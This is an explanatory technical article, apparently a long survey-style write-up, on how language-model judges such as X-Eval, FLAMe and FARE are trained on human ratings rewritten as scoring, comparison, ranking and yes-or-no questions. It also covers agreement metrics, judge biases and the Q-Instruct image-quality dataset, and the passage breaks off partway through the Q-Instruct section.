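# Training language-model judges on expert feedback rewritten as many kinds of question, and where it fails

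## What a judge model is, how it is trained and how it is tested

A judge model is a language model that scores, compares or criticises material such as a chatbot's answer, a photograph or a summary of a news article. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a function that takes the thing to judge and its context, and returns a score, a choice, a label or a piece of text. The context consists of the instructions, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer.

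People turned to judge models because both older ways of evaluating text have serious drawbacks. Human raters understand meaning and context, but they cost a lot, work slowly and disagree with one another. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text. They are fast and repeatable, but two good stories may share few phrases, and a summary can reuse most of the reference's words and still get the facts wrong. A language model can follow written criteria and apply them to as many outputs as the budget allows. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use judges' verdicts to rank models, supply rewards during training and filter machine-written training data. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect the training of new models as well as published results.

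A general judge is a general-purpose model prompted to judge, without training specific to judging. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the usual choice in early work. A fine-tuned judge is a model, usually smaller, that has been trained further on examples of judgments. Gu and colleagues give three reasons for building one. Sending material to an outside company raises privacy concerns, the company may change its model without notice and make the evaluation impossible to repeat, and the fees add up. How much the fees matter depends heavily on the general model used. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general judges whose list prices in April 2026 ranged from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

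### One judgment in several formats

Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. Answer A is "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps." Answer B is "The water in the dough gets warm and expands." A judge model can evaluate these answers in at least three ways.

| Question format | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise grading | The question, answer B, and a scale from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct and complete) | 2 |
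| Pairwise comparison | The question, both answers, and a request to name the better one | A |
| Critique | The question, answer B, and a request to explain what is good or bad in it | "The answer leaves out yeast, which produces the gas. Warmth does matter, because it speeds up fermentation, but expanding water is not the main cause." |

Other formats include rankings of three or more outputs, yes-or-no questions ("Does the answer name the main cause?") and multiple choice. Gu and colleagues find multiple choice rarer than scores, comparisons and yes-or-no questions. A comparison shows which of two outputs is better, but even the better one may be poor. Critiques give the reasons that scores leave out, but someone has to turn them into numbers before using them to rank outputs. Gu and colleagues also report that models and people agree more closely on comparisons than on scores. Many fine-tuned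 judges write a short critique before giving a score.

### Instruction tuning

The standard way to make a fine-tuned judge is instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, each paired with the answer the model should give. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 text datasets and wrote ten templates for each, so that a collection of labelled film reviews, for example, became a set of questions about whether a review is positive. Up to three templates per dataset turned the task around, for instance by asking for a film review instead of a label. The resulting model had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although its instruction tuning had left out the type of task being tested. Training on the same data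 without the instructions gave much worse results on new tasks.

Judge builders also use templates to turn labels into questions, with human ratings as the labels. A 2021 study found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at types of task they hadn't been trained on. This is a concern for judge builders because many fine-tuned judges are about that size. Builders now usually start from a small model that already follows instructions, which helps, but the model can still get worse at other tasks as it learns the ones it is trained on.

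The training objective is simple. Write x for the instruction, including the material to judge, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the reference answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term contains the probability that the model gives to the next token of the reference answer, given the instruction and the reference tokens so far. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the sum covers only the answer, so the model is not trained to write the instruction. If a reference answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. If an update raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.33.

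This formula doesn't check whether the reference judgment is sound. It also treats scores as words rather than numbers. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) point out in *TRACT* that when the correct score is 1, the loss is the same whether the model puts probability on "5" or on "2". They add a second term, the squared distance between the correct score and the average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. When the correct score is 1, the ordinary loss is the same for a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 as for one that splits it evenly between 1 and 2. The second term is 4 for the first model, whose average is 3, and 0.25 for the second, whose average is 1.5.

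### The pipeline and its errors

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of a fine-tuned judge into data collection, prompt design and training. For judges that learn from people, five steps are clearer, because a different error can enter at each.

1. Collect outputs. Developers gather the answers, summaries or images that people will judge. If the good and bad ones lie far apart, the training data contains few close calls. de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built pairs of medical answers with a controlled gap in quality. Their best trained judge picked the better answer in 90% of the pairs with the widest gaps and 69% of those with the narrowest.
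2. Collect human judgments. Raters give scores, choose between outputs or write critiques. They make mistakes and differ in taste, and a judge trained on their labels inherits those biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns.
3. Convert the judgments. A template or a teacher model, meaning a stronger model that writes training material, turns each judgment into one or more instruction-response pairs. This step can lose information or invent it. A template that turns average ratings of 3.4 and 3.3 into "the first is better" presents a near-tie as a fact. A teacher model may supply a reason that the rater never had.
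4. Fine-tune. The model may pick up the format of the training questions without learning much about quality. Huang and colleagues concluded that the four fine-tuned judges in their study had become classifiers for one task, overfitted to their training data.
5. Test against held-out human judgments. An in-domain test, which comes from the same sources and has the same format as the training data, will not expose overfitting. Some tests contain no human judgments at all. GPT-4 labelled both the training data and the test data of JudgeLM and Prometheus, two judges from 2023, so a high score on those tests means agreement with the teacher.

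### Three sources of training labels

A judge's training labels can come from human ratings, human critiques or a teacher model alone. Humans supply less of the content at each step in that order.

Templates can turn human ratings into training questions without a teacher model. *X-EVAL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used templates to convert existing scores for dialogue, summaries and sentences generated from data into scoring, comparison, ranking and yes-or-no questions. Every answer in such a dataset comes from a person's score, but the scores don't include reasons, so the judge cannot learn any from them.

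Written critiques contain reasons but are untidy, and a teacher model can rewrite them as questions and answers. If a rater wrote "the sky is overexposed but the face is sharp", the teacher might produce "Which part of the photo is overexposed?" with the answer "The sky", and a second question about the face. The teacher rewords the rater's content and sometimes introduces mistakes. Shepherd, a critique model from 2023, was also trained on written human feedback, along with other data.

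In the third case, a teacher model writes the judgments. Chiang and colleagues trained their judge on the Feedback Collection, which has roughly 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 wrote the outputs, evaluations and scores. This is cheap, and every score comes with an explanation, but no person has confirmed that the explanation is right.

Developers can sometimes check the teacher's judgments against known answers. De Oliveira and colleagues deliberately damaged correct medical answers, by deleting details of a clinical trial or changing the numbers in a calculation, so they knew which answer in each pair was better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote judgments, and the team kept about 48,000 that had a valid form and agreed with the known answer. The method needs a correct answer to start from, so it doesn't work for matters such as style or beauty. The best of the team's judges, which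 had 8 billion parameters and a further round of training by reward, matched or beat general judges on two of five tasks but trailed them on average.

### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, or percent agreement, is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. For numerical scores, researchers more often report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores, x and y, follow a straight line:

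r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and r runs from −1 to 1. Chiang and colleagues' method, which also retrained the judge on the model's own written reasoning, raised the average r with the reference scores of four tests from 0.557 to 0.650. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how closely the two sets agree on the order of the items.

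A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's scores without matching them. If people give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, both correlations are a perfect 1 and the accuracy is zero. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with people on trivia answers from nine models. A simple text search for the reference answer put the models in almost the same order as people did (ρ of 0.99), but its chance-corrected agreement with people on individual answers was only 64, where 100 is perfect. Such a judge is good enough for choosing between models but would be a poor way to decide whether a given answer is correct.

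Accuracy has a different weakness, which shows up when most items deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement. C is the agreement expected by chance if the judge and the human each kept their overall share of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Suppose experts pass 93 of 100 items, and a judge passes all 100, including the seven bad ones. The two agree on 93 items, so A, which is also the judge's accuracy, is 0.93. By chance, both would pass an item with probability 1 × 0.93 and both would fail it with probability 0 × 0.07, so C is also 0.93 and kappa is zero.

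A second judge fails four of the seven bad items and wrongly fails four good ones, so it also agrees with the experts on 93 items. For this judge, C is (0.92 × 0.93) + (0.08 × 0.07), or about 0.861, and kappa is 0.50.

Reported accuracy and kappa can differ greatly. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations with human preferences, Norman and colleagues' 21 general judges had accuracies between 0.79 and 0.85 but kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had an accuracy of 0.849. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of about 0.77, but they report 0.51. Ties probably account for much of the remaining difference, because the accuracy figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them.

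Kappa drops when one label is rare, even when raw agreement stays the same. Agreement of 93% gives a kappa of 0.86 if the experts pass half the items, but 0.50 for the second judge above. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore argues against using kappa to choose judges when the correct labels are known. Thakur and colleagues replaced it with Scott's pi, a similar measure that estimates chance agreement from the two raters' combined labels. It is sensible to report raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure and the share of items that people passed.

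### Three common biases

A judge model with position bias tends to choose an output because of its place in the prompt. One with length bias tends to prefer longer outputs whatever their content. One with self-preference tends to favour its own outputs, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to how familiar the text is to the model.

Researchers test for position bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders. Gu and colleagues cite an early case with ChatGPT as the judge, in which answers from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could beat ChatGPT's own just by being placed second. Position bias now varies widely between judges. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the share of wins for the first position differed from one half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B still gave nearly identical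 verdicts when the team repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is fair. Length bias was close to zero for all 21 judges, though the team used only one prompt for comparisons.

### Who counts as an expert

In this literature, "expert" can mean lay people with some training in the rating task, students of a subject or working professionals. The human raters used for comparison are often less specialised than the subject would suggest. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of new Korean words, used three native speakers as raters, one of them a language expert. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which deals with biomedical claims, two biotech students checked the outputs.

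Experts also disagree, so a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts agree with one another. On Thakur and colleagues' trivia questions, people matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so a judge that fell short was plainly making mistakes. Other tasks are much less clear-cut. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts and two judge models checked which claims an answer contained. Kappa averaged 0.48 between two experts, compared with 0.59 between one model and an expert and 0.55 between the other model and an expert. This does not mean the models are better than the experts, because the reference itself is noisy. The experts' agreement with one another was even below the minimum the study had set in advance for calling a judge adequate.

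A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on how the experts' opinions are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of the experts on 51%.

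## X-Eval and FLAMe: human ratings rewritten as several kinds of question

Most published human ratings of machine-written text are bare numbers, such as 3.3 out of 5 for the coherence of a summary. In 2023, researchers at Virginia Tech, Fudan University and Amazon used templates to turn such numbers into several kinds of question, and trained a small judge, X-Eval, on those questions. Google then used a similar idea to train a judge called FLAMe on millions of human judgments. Salesforce's FARE, from 2025, was also trained on millions of examples, but much more of its training data came from models.

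### UniEval, the forerunner

X-Eval computes its scores in the same way as an earlier judge, UniEval. To build UniEval, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, turned every quality they wanted to measure into a yes-or-no question, for example whether a summary is coherent. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

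score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. A judge that has only learned to answer yes or no can therefore still rank outputs.

Zhong and colleagues considered large-scale human scoring too expensive, so they generated their training data with rules. They used reference summaries as good examples and damaged copies as bad ones. To make a summary incoherent, they replaced one of its sentences with one from a similar summary. To make it factually wrong, they changed numbers and names or swapped words for their opposites. To make it less fluent, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a run of words. They produced 30,000 examples per quality at almost no cost, but some of the labels are wrong. They acknowledge that a sentence can lose a few unimportant words and still read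 well, yet the rules always label it as bad.

Before this training, the model had been trained on 185,523 yes-or-no questions from related tasks, such as whether one statement follows from another. UniEval's average Spearman correlation with human scores on SummEval, a test of news summaries, was 0.474. It fell to 0.422 without those earlier questions, or to 0.443 when the model learned all the qualities at once instead of one after another.

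### Three summaries, ten training items

X-Eval starts from human scores. Suppose three people rate the coherence of three summaries of the same article from 1 to 5. Summary A gets 5, 5 and 4 (average 4.67), B gets 3, 4 and 3 (average 3.33), and C gets 3, 3 and 3 (average 3). Templates can turn these averages into ten training items. In this example, the scoring template rounds each average to the nearest whole number, and the yes-or-no template gives "yes" as the answer for any average above 3.

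| Question format | Question | Answers | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | How coherent is this summary, from 1 to 5? | A: 5; B: 3; C: 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | Which of these two summaries is more coherent? | A over B; A over C; B over C | 3 |
| Ranking | Put these three summaries in order of coherence. | A, B, C | 1 |
| Yes-or-no | Is this summary coherent? | A: yes; B: yes; C: no | 3 |

The ten items add no human information, because anyone who knows the three averages could write all of them. Each item alone contains less information than the averages. In an example from Liu and colleagues, people gave a reply in a conversation about renting a flat 0.67 out of 1 for relevance. The scoring item turns this into a 1, and the yes-or-no item turns it into a "yes". The extra items can still give the model practice with different instructions, which Wei and colleagues had found useful for tasks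 a model was not trained on.

The templates also give inconsistent results for B and C. The two have equal scores in the scoring items, B is ahead in the comparison and the ranking, and they get opposite answers in the yes-or-no items. These results depend on one rater's 4 for B. If that rater had given B a 2, B's average would be 2.67 and three of the ten answers would change.

A simple model of rater error shows how much the gap matters. Let d be the true difference between two summaries, and let σ be the standard deviation of the error in each average. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that the averages put the two summaries in the wrong order is

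P(wrong order) = Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ at 0.4, a true difference of 1.33, like the one between A and B, comes out reversed about 1% of the time. A difference of 0.33, like the one between B and C, comes out reversed about 28% of the time. The training item looks equally certain in both cases. Builders can leave out close pairs or allow a tie as an answer. Liu and colleagues did the latter for one source, with 2,000 comparisons of dialogue replies in which the model could choose "none of the above".

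### The data behind X-Eval

Liu and colleagues drew on 10 existing datasets covering dialogue, summaries and data-to-text generation, in which a system writes sentences from structured records such as hotel listings. They call the converted collection AspectInstruct. An "aspect" is a quality such as fluency or relevance. Each instruction describes the task, defines the aspect and specifies the form of the answer. Where the original guidelines didn't define an aspect, three graduate students wrote a definition and revised it until they agreed.

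AspectInstruct has 65 tasks and 27 aspects. Liu and colleagues used 32 tasks and 14 aspects for training and kept 33 tasks and 13 new aspects for testing. No dataset appears in both sets. They report 55,602 training items, which is the sum of the counts in their appendix: 24,000 scoring items, 22,954 yes-or-no items, 6,660 comparisons and 1,988 rankings.

The appendix also lists 105,000 yes-or-no items from UniEval, whose answers come from rules instead of raters. The stated total leaves these out, but X-Eval was very probably trained on them. Six of the 14 training aspects have no other items, including dialogue naturalness, engagingness and groundedness (how well a reply uses a given fact). X-Eval's results on those six aspects therefore can't be credited to human ratings of the same aspects.

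### Two training stages

The base model was Flan-T5-large, an instruction-following model with about 780 million parameters. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained it on the mixture of four question formats.

The second stage uses links between aspects. For instance, a reply that sounds unnatural is unlikely to be engaging. Liu and colleagues therefore added the known ratings for a dataset's other aspects, which they call auxiliary aspects, to each training question. They used a template to put these ratings into words. A consistency rating of 0.9 out of 1 became a statement that the sentence is consistent with its source, and a rating of 0.5 or below became a negative statement.

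When X-Eval judges new text, it has no human ratings to consult, so it makes its own:

1. A separate model compares the definition of the target aspect with the other definitions and picks the closest one.
2. X-Eval answers a yes-or-no question about that auxiliary aspect.
3. A template turns the answer into a sentence and adds it to the input.
4. X-Eval answers the yes-or-no question about the target aspect, and UniEval's formula turns the two probabilities into a score.

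The second stage helped most on unfamiliar aspects. On single replies in FED, a dialogue test with aspects that X-Eval had not trained on, it raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.342 to 0.398. On Topical-Chat, a dialogue test with familiar aspects, the correlation rose only from 0.592 to 0.605. Wrong auxiliary answers can lower the correlation. On Topical-Chat, it was 0.600 with no auxiliary answer, 0.564 with random ones and 0.664 with the true human ratings.

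Larger models were not always better judges. Increasing the size from 780 million to 3 billion parameters helped only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter version based on LLaMA did worse on average (0.416 against 0.454), although Liu and colleagues trained it with a method that updates few parameters.

### Results against GPT-4

Liu and colleagues compared X-Eval with G-Eval, which prompts a general judge (here GPT-4) to fill in an evaluation form. The table gives average Spearman correlations with human ratings.

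| Test | Aspects | Flan-T5 before training | X-Eval | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat (single replies) | Seen | 0.214 | 0.605 | 0.588 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | Seen | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.514 |
| FED (single replies) | Unseen | 0.247 | 0.398 | 0.455 |
| FED (whole dialogues) | Unseen | 0.395 | 0.485 | 0.573 |
| SFRES and SFHOT (data-to-text) | Unseen type of task | 0.225 | 0.303 | 0.269 |

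These were good results for such a small model in 2023. But X-Eval's win over GPT-4 on Topical-Chat comes mostly from one aspect, groundedness, where X-Eval scored 0.728 and GPT-4 scored 0.551. On the other three aspects, X-Eval averaged 0.564 and GPT-4 averaged 0.600. GPT-4 was also ahead on Topical-Chat when measured by Pearson's r, 0.575 to 0.540. Groundedness is one of the aspects whose training items came from UniEval's rules, and Flan-T5 already scored 0.436 on it before this training.

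X-Eval's gain over UniEval on familiar aspects is smaller than its tables suggest, because Liu and colleagues quote the weaker of UniEval's two versions. The better version scored 0.474 on SummEval and 0.577 on Topical-Chat, so X-Eval led by 0.006 on SummEval and 0.028 on Topical-Chat.

The difference is much clearer on unseen aspects. UniEval's correlation was 0.215 on single replies in FED and 0.030, or almost none, on whole dialogues. Liu and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to single replies. X-Eval avoided most of that problem, but its training did not help on every aspect. The correlation for flexibility, meaning how well a chatbot copes with a wide range of conversations, fell from 0.424 before training to 0.324 after.

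### Did the extra formats help?

To find out, Liu and colleagues retrained the first-stage model four times, leaving out one format each time. These are again average Spearman correlations.

| Formats in training | Topical-Chat | FED | Summaries | Data-to-text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.592 | 0.375 | 0.480 | 0.295 | 0.436 |
| Without scoring | 0.547 | 0.281 | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.392 |
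| Without comparison | 0.554 | 0.347 | 0.448 | 0.293 | 0.411 |
| Without ranking | 0.591 | 0.354 | 0.433 | 0.252 | 0.408 |
| Without yes-or-no | 0.579 | 0.357 | 0.418 | 0.284 | 0.410 |

The full mixture has the best average, and leaving out the scoring items lowers it most. Leaving out the yes-or-no items lowers it by only 0.026, even though X-Eval always gives its final score by answering a yes-or-no question. The model trained without them must have learned something from the other formats that helps it answer yes-or-no questions.

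The experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity, because leaving out a format also removes its items. Scoring accounts for 43% of the 55,602 items, so the larger drop from removing it may simply reflect less training. This explanation fits ranking less well. Ranking makes up less than 4% of the items, but removing it lowered the result by 0.028, slightly more than removing the yes-or-no items did. Rankings may be unusually useful, or differences of this size may arise by chance between training runs, and one figure per variant isn't enough to tell which. A fairer test would keep the number of items fixed and change only the mixture.

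Later work gives no simple rule for combining kinds of question. *Pair2Score* (2026) trained essay graders first on comparisons and then on scores. Across three essay traits and 15 evaluations, skill at comparing essays did not by itself predict whether the first step would improve scoring. One pass through the comparisons helped more reliably than longer training. Prometheus 2, a judge from 2024, did worse when its developers trained one model on both scoring and comparison than when they trained a separate model on each and merged the two. Mixed training remains common. *mR3* (2025), a multilingual family of judges, for example, combines scores, comparisons and true-or-false verdicts, each with an explanation.

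### FLAMe: millions of human judgments in one form

X-Eval involved asking more questions about the same ratings, whereas Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) collected many more ratings for FLAMe, described in *Foundational Autoraters*. They assembled 5.3 million human judgments from public datasets, divided into 102 training tasks, and kept another 53 tasks for evaluation. They accepted only datasets with human labels and permissive licences, partly because companies such as OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models.

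The datasets came in many forms and were often poorly documented. The team spent three to four hours on each one, reading the original research and asking its authors about unclear points. They then wrote instructions for every task, based on the human raters' instructions where these existed, and put everything into a single text format with three blocks: instructions, context and evaluation. In one example, the context is a news article about a council selling a bronze sculpture by Henry Moore, and a summary that describes a woman "sitting on a concrete plinth". The question is whether the article supports the whole summary. The evaluation block contains the answer "No" and an explanation that the article never mentions the plinth.

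Comparisons and scores make up more than half of the collection. The rest is classification, such as yes-or-no questions, and open-ended answers. Some datasets supply several tasks. HelpSteer, for instance, has ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each can become its own task. The count of 5.3 million is generous, since it includes pairs of correct and faulty programs, paraphrase detection and tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Vu and colleagues also added some ordinary instruction data so that the model would keep following general instructions.

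The FLAMe team expected a collection this large and varied to reduce the effect of poor ratings. That is reasonable for random mistakes, because one rater's errors don't affect other datasets, but it doesn't correct for tastes that raters share. If most of them like confident answers, more ratings will only reinforce that preference. Few of the raters can have been specialists. The collection includes votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers.

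FLAMe's base model was PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion parameters. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 960,000 examples in total, which is less than a fifth of the collection. Vu and colleagues capped each task's weight in the mixture at 65,536 examples to stop large datasets from dominating.

They also made two variants for RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety:

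- FLAMe-RM had 50 further steps on four comparison datasets that FLAMe had already used. At eight examples per step, that is only 400 examples, but accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.0% to 87.8%. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much about quality. It probably learned to apply what it knew to this kind of comparison.
- FLAMe-Opt-RM began again from PaLM-2 with a different mixture. The team trained a partly finished FLAMe briefly on each task, checked whether its RewardBench results improved, and gave the helpful tasks more weight. This variant reached 87.0% with about 25 times less training data than FLAMe.

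The second result is not a fair test of performance on new material, because the team used RewardBench itself to choose the mixture. Vu and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that the benchmark has no separate development set. They argue that FLAMe-Opt-RM did not overfit, since it held up on other tasks. But in their own results, it scored well below plain FLAMe on a test of text continuations (48.7 versus 69.9) and on HelpSteer (35.9 versus 48.4).

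#### FLAMe against general judges

At least one FLAMe variant beat GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 on eight of 12 benchmarks, and plain FLAMe did so on six. One of these is HelpSteer, an in-domain test, and another uses scores from a summary dataset whose comparisons were in the training data.

Several of the leads are too small to mean much. Vu and colleagues used at most 256 examples per task to save money, except on RewardBench. At an accuracy near 60%, the standard error for a task of that size is about 3 percentage points. FLAMe-RM's lead over GPT-4 in judging poems was 0.6 points. On LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether documents support claims, FLAMe scored 81.1 and GPT-4 scored 80.6.

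Comparison with the untrained base model is better evidence that the human judgments helped. Training raised PaLM-2-24B's score from 62.9 to 86.0 on RewardBench and from 54.8 to 81.1 on LLM-AggreFact. But FLAMe was no better than PaLM-2 at judging paraphrases and slightly worse on poems.

Vu and colleagues found patterns in RewardBench that a judge could use to score well without understanding the answers. The preferred answer was the longer one in 79.1% of the chat pairs but only 6.5% of the mathematics pairs. In the safety pairs, preferred answers contained the word "sorry" nearly 23% more often than rejected ones.

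#### Measured bias

Vu and colleagues tested for bias with CoBBLEr, a benchmark that covers six kinds. In the table, 0 is the ideal.

| Bias | FLAMe | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers an answer because of its position | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Changes its verdict when it sees the names of the models | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Prefers longer or shorter answers | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Prefers its own answers | 0.38 | 0.78 |
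| Follows a claim that most people prefer one answer | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Gets distracted by irrelevant remarks | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Vu and colleagues conclude that FLAMe does as well as GPT-4 or better in all six categories, but in the table FLAMe is more easily swayed by a supposed majority. The whole difference in the averages comes from model names and self-preference. Over the other four categories, both models average about 0.07. Developers can avoid the model-name bias by hiding the names. FLAMe also has a real advantage on position bias, which is harder to remove because one answer always has to come first.

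### FARE: more data, much of it from models

By 2025, developers wanted judges that could check reasoning as well as chat. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce trained the FARE judges on 2.5 million examples in five formats. Two of these, comparisons and single ratings, also appear in X-Eval and FLAMe. In the other three, the judge finds the wrong step in a solution, checks an answer against a reference, or decides without a reference whether an answer is correct.

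About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. As in FLAMe, Xu and colleagues followed the original rating instructions where possible and wrote new ones otherwise. Unlike FLAMe, which excluded labels written by models, they accepted both model and human labels.

They made the remaining examples themselves. For each question with a known answer, they collected up to 20 responses from a pool of 12 models in six families and graded them against that answer. They then paired a right and a wrong response to the same question to form a comparison. For software tools, a program introduced errors into correct commands, for example by removing an argument or giving a value the wrong type. This resembles UniEval's method of damaging good text, but an invalid command is more clearly wrong than a slightly awkward sentence.

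FARE also had to learn to write critiques, which most of the datasets don't contain. For most of this work, Xu and colleagues used rejection sampling instead of a teacher model. The judge wrote four critiques with verdicts for each example. The team trained it on one critique chosen at random from those whose verdicts matched the label, and discarded the example if none matched. The updated judge then repeated the process on a new batch. The team removed the critique from 40% of the kept examples for the smaller judge and 60% for the larger one, and trained on the verdict alone.

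This check covers only the verdict. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that guessed at random would get at least one of four verdicts right 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), whatever reasons it gave. Discarding failed examples removes some with wrong labels, but it may also remove sound human judgments that the model could not reach, which are the examples it could learn most from.

FARE therefore relies on models for some of its labels, many of the answers it learns to judge, and its critiques. The smaller judge also gets a first round of training on judgments from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. People supply the remaining labels in the existing datasets. When a question has a known answer, FARE uses that answer instead of a human opinion.

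#### FARE against general judges

Xu and colleagues trained two judges, one with 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 and one with 20 billion from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The table compares the larger judge with its base model and with GPT-5, a leading general model at the time. The first three tests count a verdict as correct only if the judge gives it with the two answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

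| Test | Task | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Choose the correct answer | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | Choose the correct answer, with more varied reasoning | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| When2Call | Choose the right use of a software tool | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench | Find the wrong step in a mathematical solution | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
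| VerifyBench-Hard | Check an answer against a reference | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

Training improved the base model on every test in the table. FARE-20B came close to GPT-5 at finding wrong steps, but it was more than 20 points behind on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench. It won narrowly on When2Call, but the win is less impressive because the training data included preference pairs from the same source.

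FARE-20B was also useful for choosing among several answers to the same problem. Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.7% of a set of mathematics problems when it gave a single answer to each, and 50.8% when FARE-20B chose from ten of its answers. A perfect judge would have reached 53.5%. The smaller FARE-8B sometimes lowered the scores of stronger models. On one set of competition problems, its choices reduced Qwen2.5-32B's score from 75.2% to 70.0%.

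The value of the critiques depended on the judge. FARE-8B did better on comparisons when it gave its verdict without a critique, averaging 69.2 instead of 66.0. This fits the worry that some of the critiques it was trained on did little to support their verdicts. When FARE-20B skipped both the critique and its preliminary reasoning, it scored only slightly lower on comparisons, but its score for finding wrong steps fell from 84.4 to 73.3.

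The main bias Xu and colleagues measured was sensitivity to the order of the two responses. FARE-8B gave the same verdict in both orders 82.3% of the time, up from 72.6% before this training, and FARE-20B rose from 77.8% to 82.9%. Consistency improved steadily with more training data, but both judges remained less consistent than GPT-4.1 (85.5%).

Most of these tests have objectively correct answers, but Xu and colleagues also used two sets of chat responses that people had rated from 1 to 5. FARE-20B's Pearson correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.633, compared with 0.670 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 0.699 for LMUnit-70B, a larger fine-tuned judge. Single ratings were the smallest part of FARE's training data, and the millions of examples in other formats were not enough for it to match either model.

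## Q-Instruct: written human feedback turned into question-answer pairs by GPT

Written comments have no fixed form, so developers use a teacher model rather than templates to turn them into questions. For *Q-Instruct*, released in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024, Wu, Zhang and colleagues asked people to describe the quality of nearly 19,000 images. They had ChatGPT turn the descriptions into questions and answers, then trained vision-language models (language models that also accept images) on the result. These models judge "low-level" properties such as sharpness, noise, brightness and colour, rather than what an image shows. Developers later reused the pipeline for AesExpert, a model that judges beauty.

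### 58,000 descriptions of image quality

The human feedback forms its own dataset, Q-Pathway, which covers 18,973 images. More than half come from SPAQ, a collection of smartphone photographs. The rest include other everyday photographs, 984 AI-generated images and 1,012 clean photographs that the team damaged with one of 15 artificial distortions. Good images outnumber bad ones in the source datasets, so the team sampled them to balance the two, which lowered the average human score from 65 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

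Thirty-nine people wrote the feedback in a laboratory. They had trained on how to rate overall quality and which words to use for particular defects, but Wu and colleagues don't describe them as professionals. Every image received at least three feedbacks. The 58,000 feedbacks come to about 1,500 per person, and the team discouraged anyone from doing more than 30 images in a row. The feedbacks average 46 words, describing the image's low-level properties and ending with a verdict such as "poor" or "very good".

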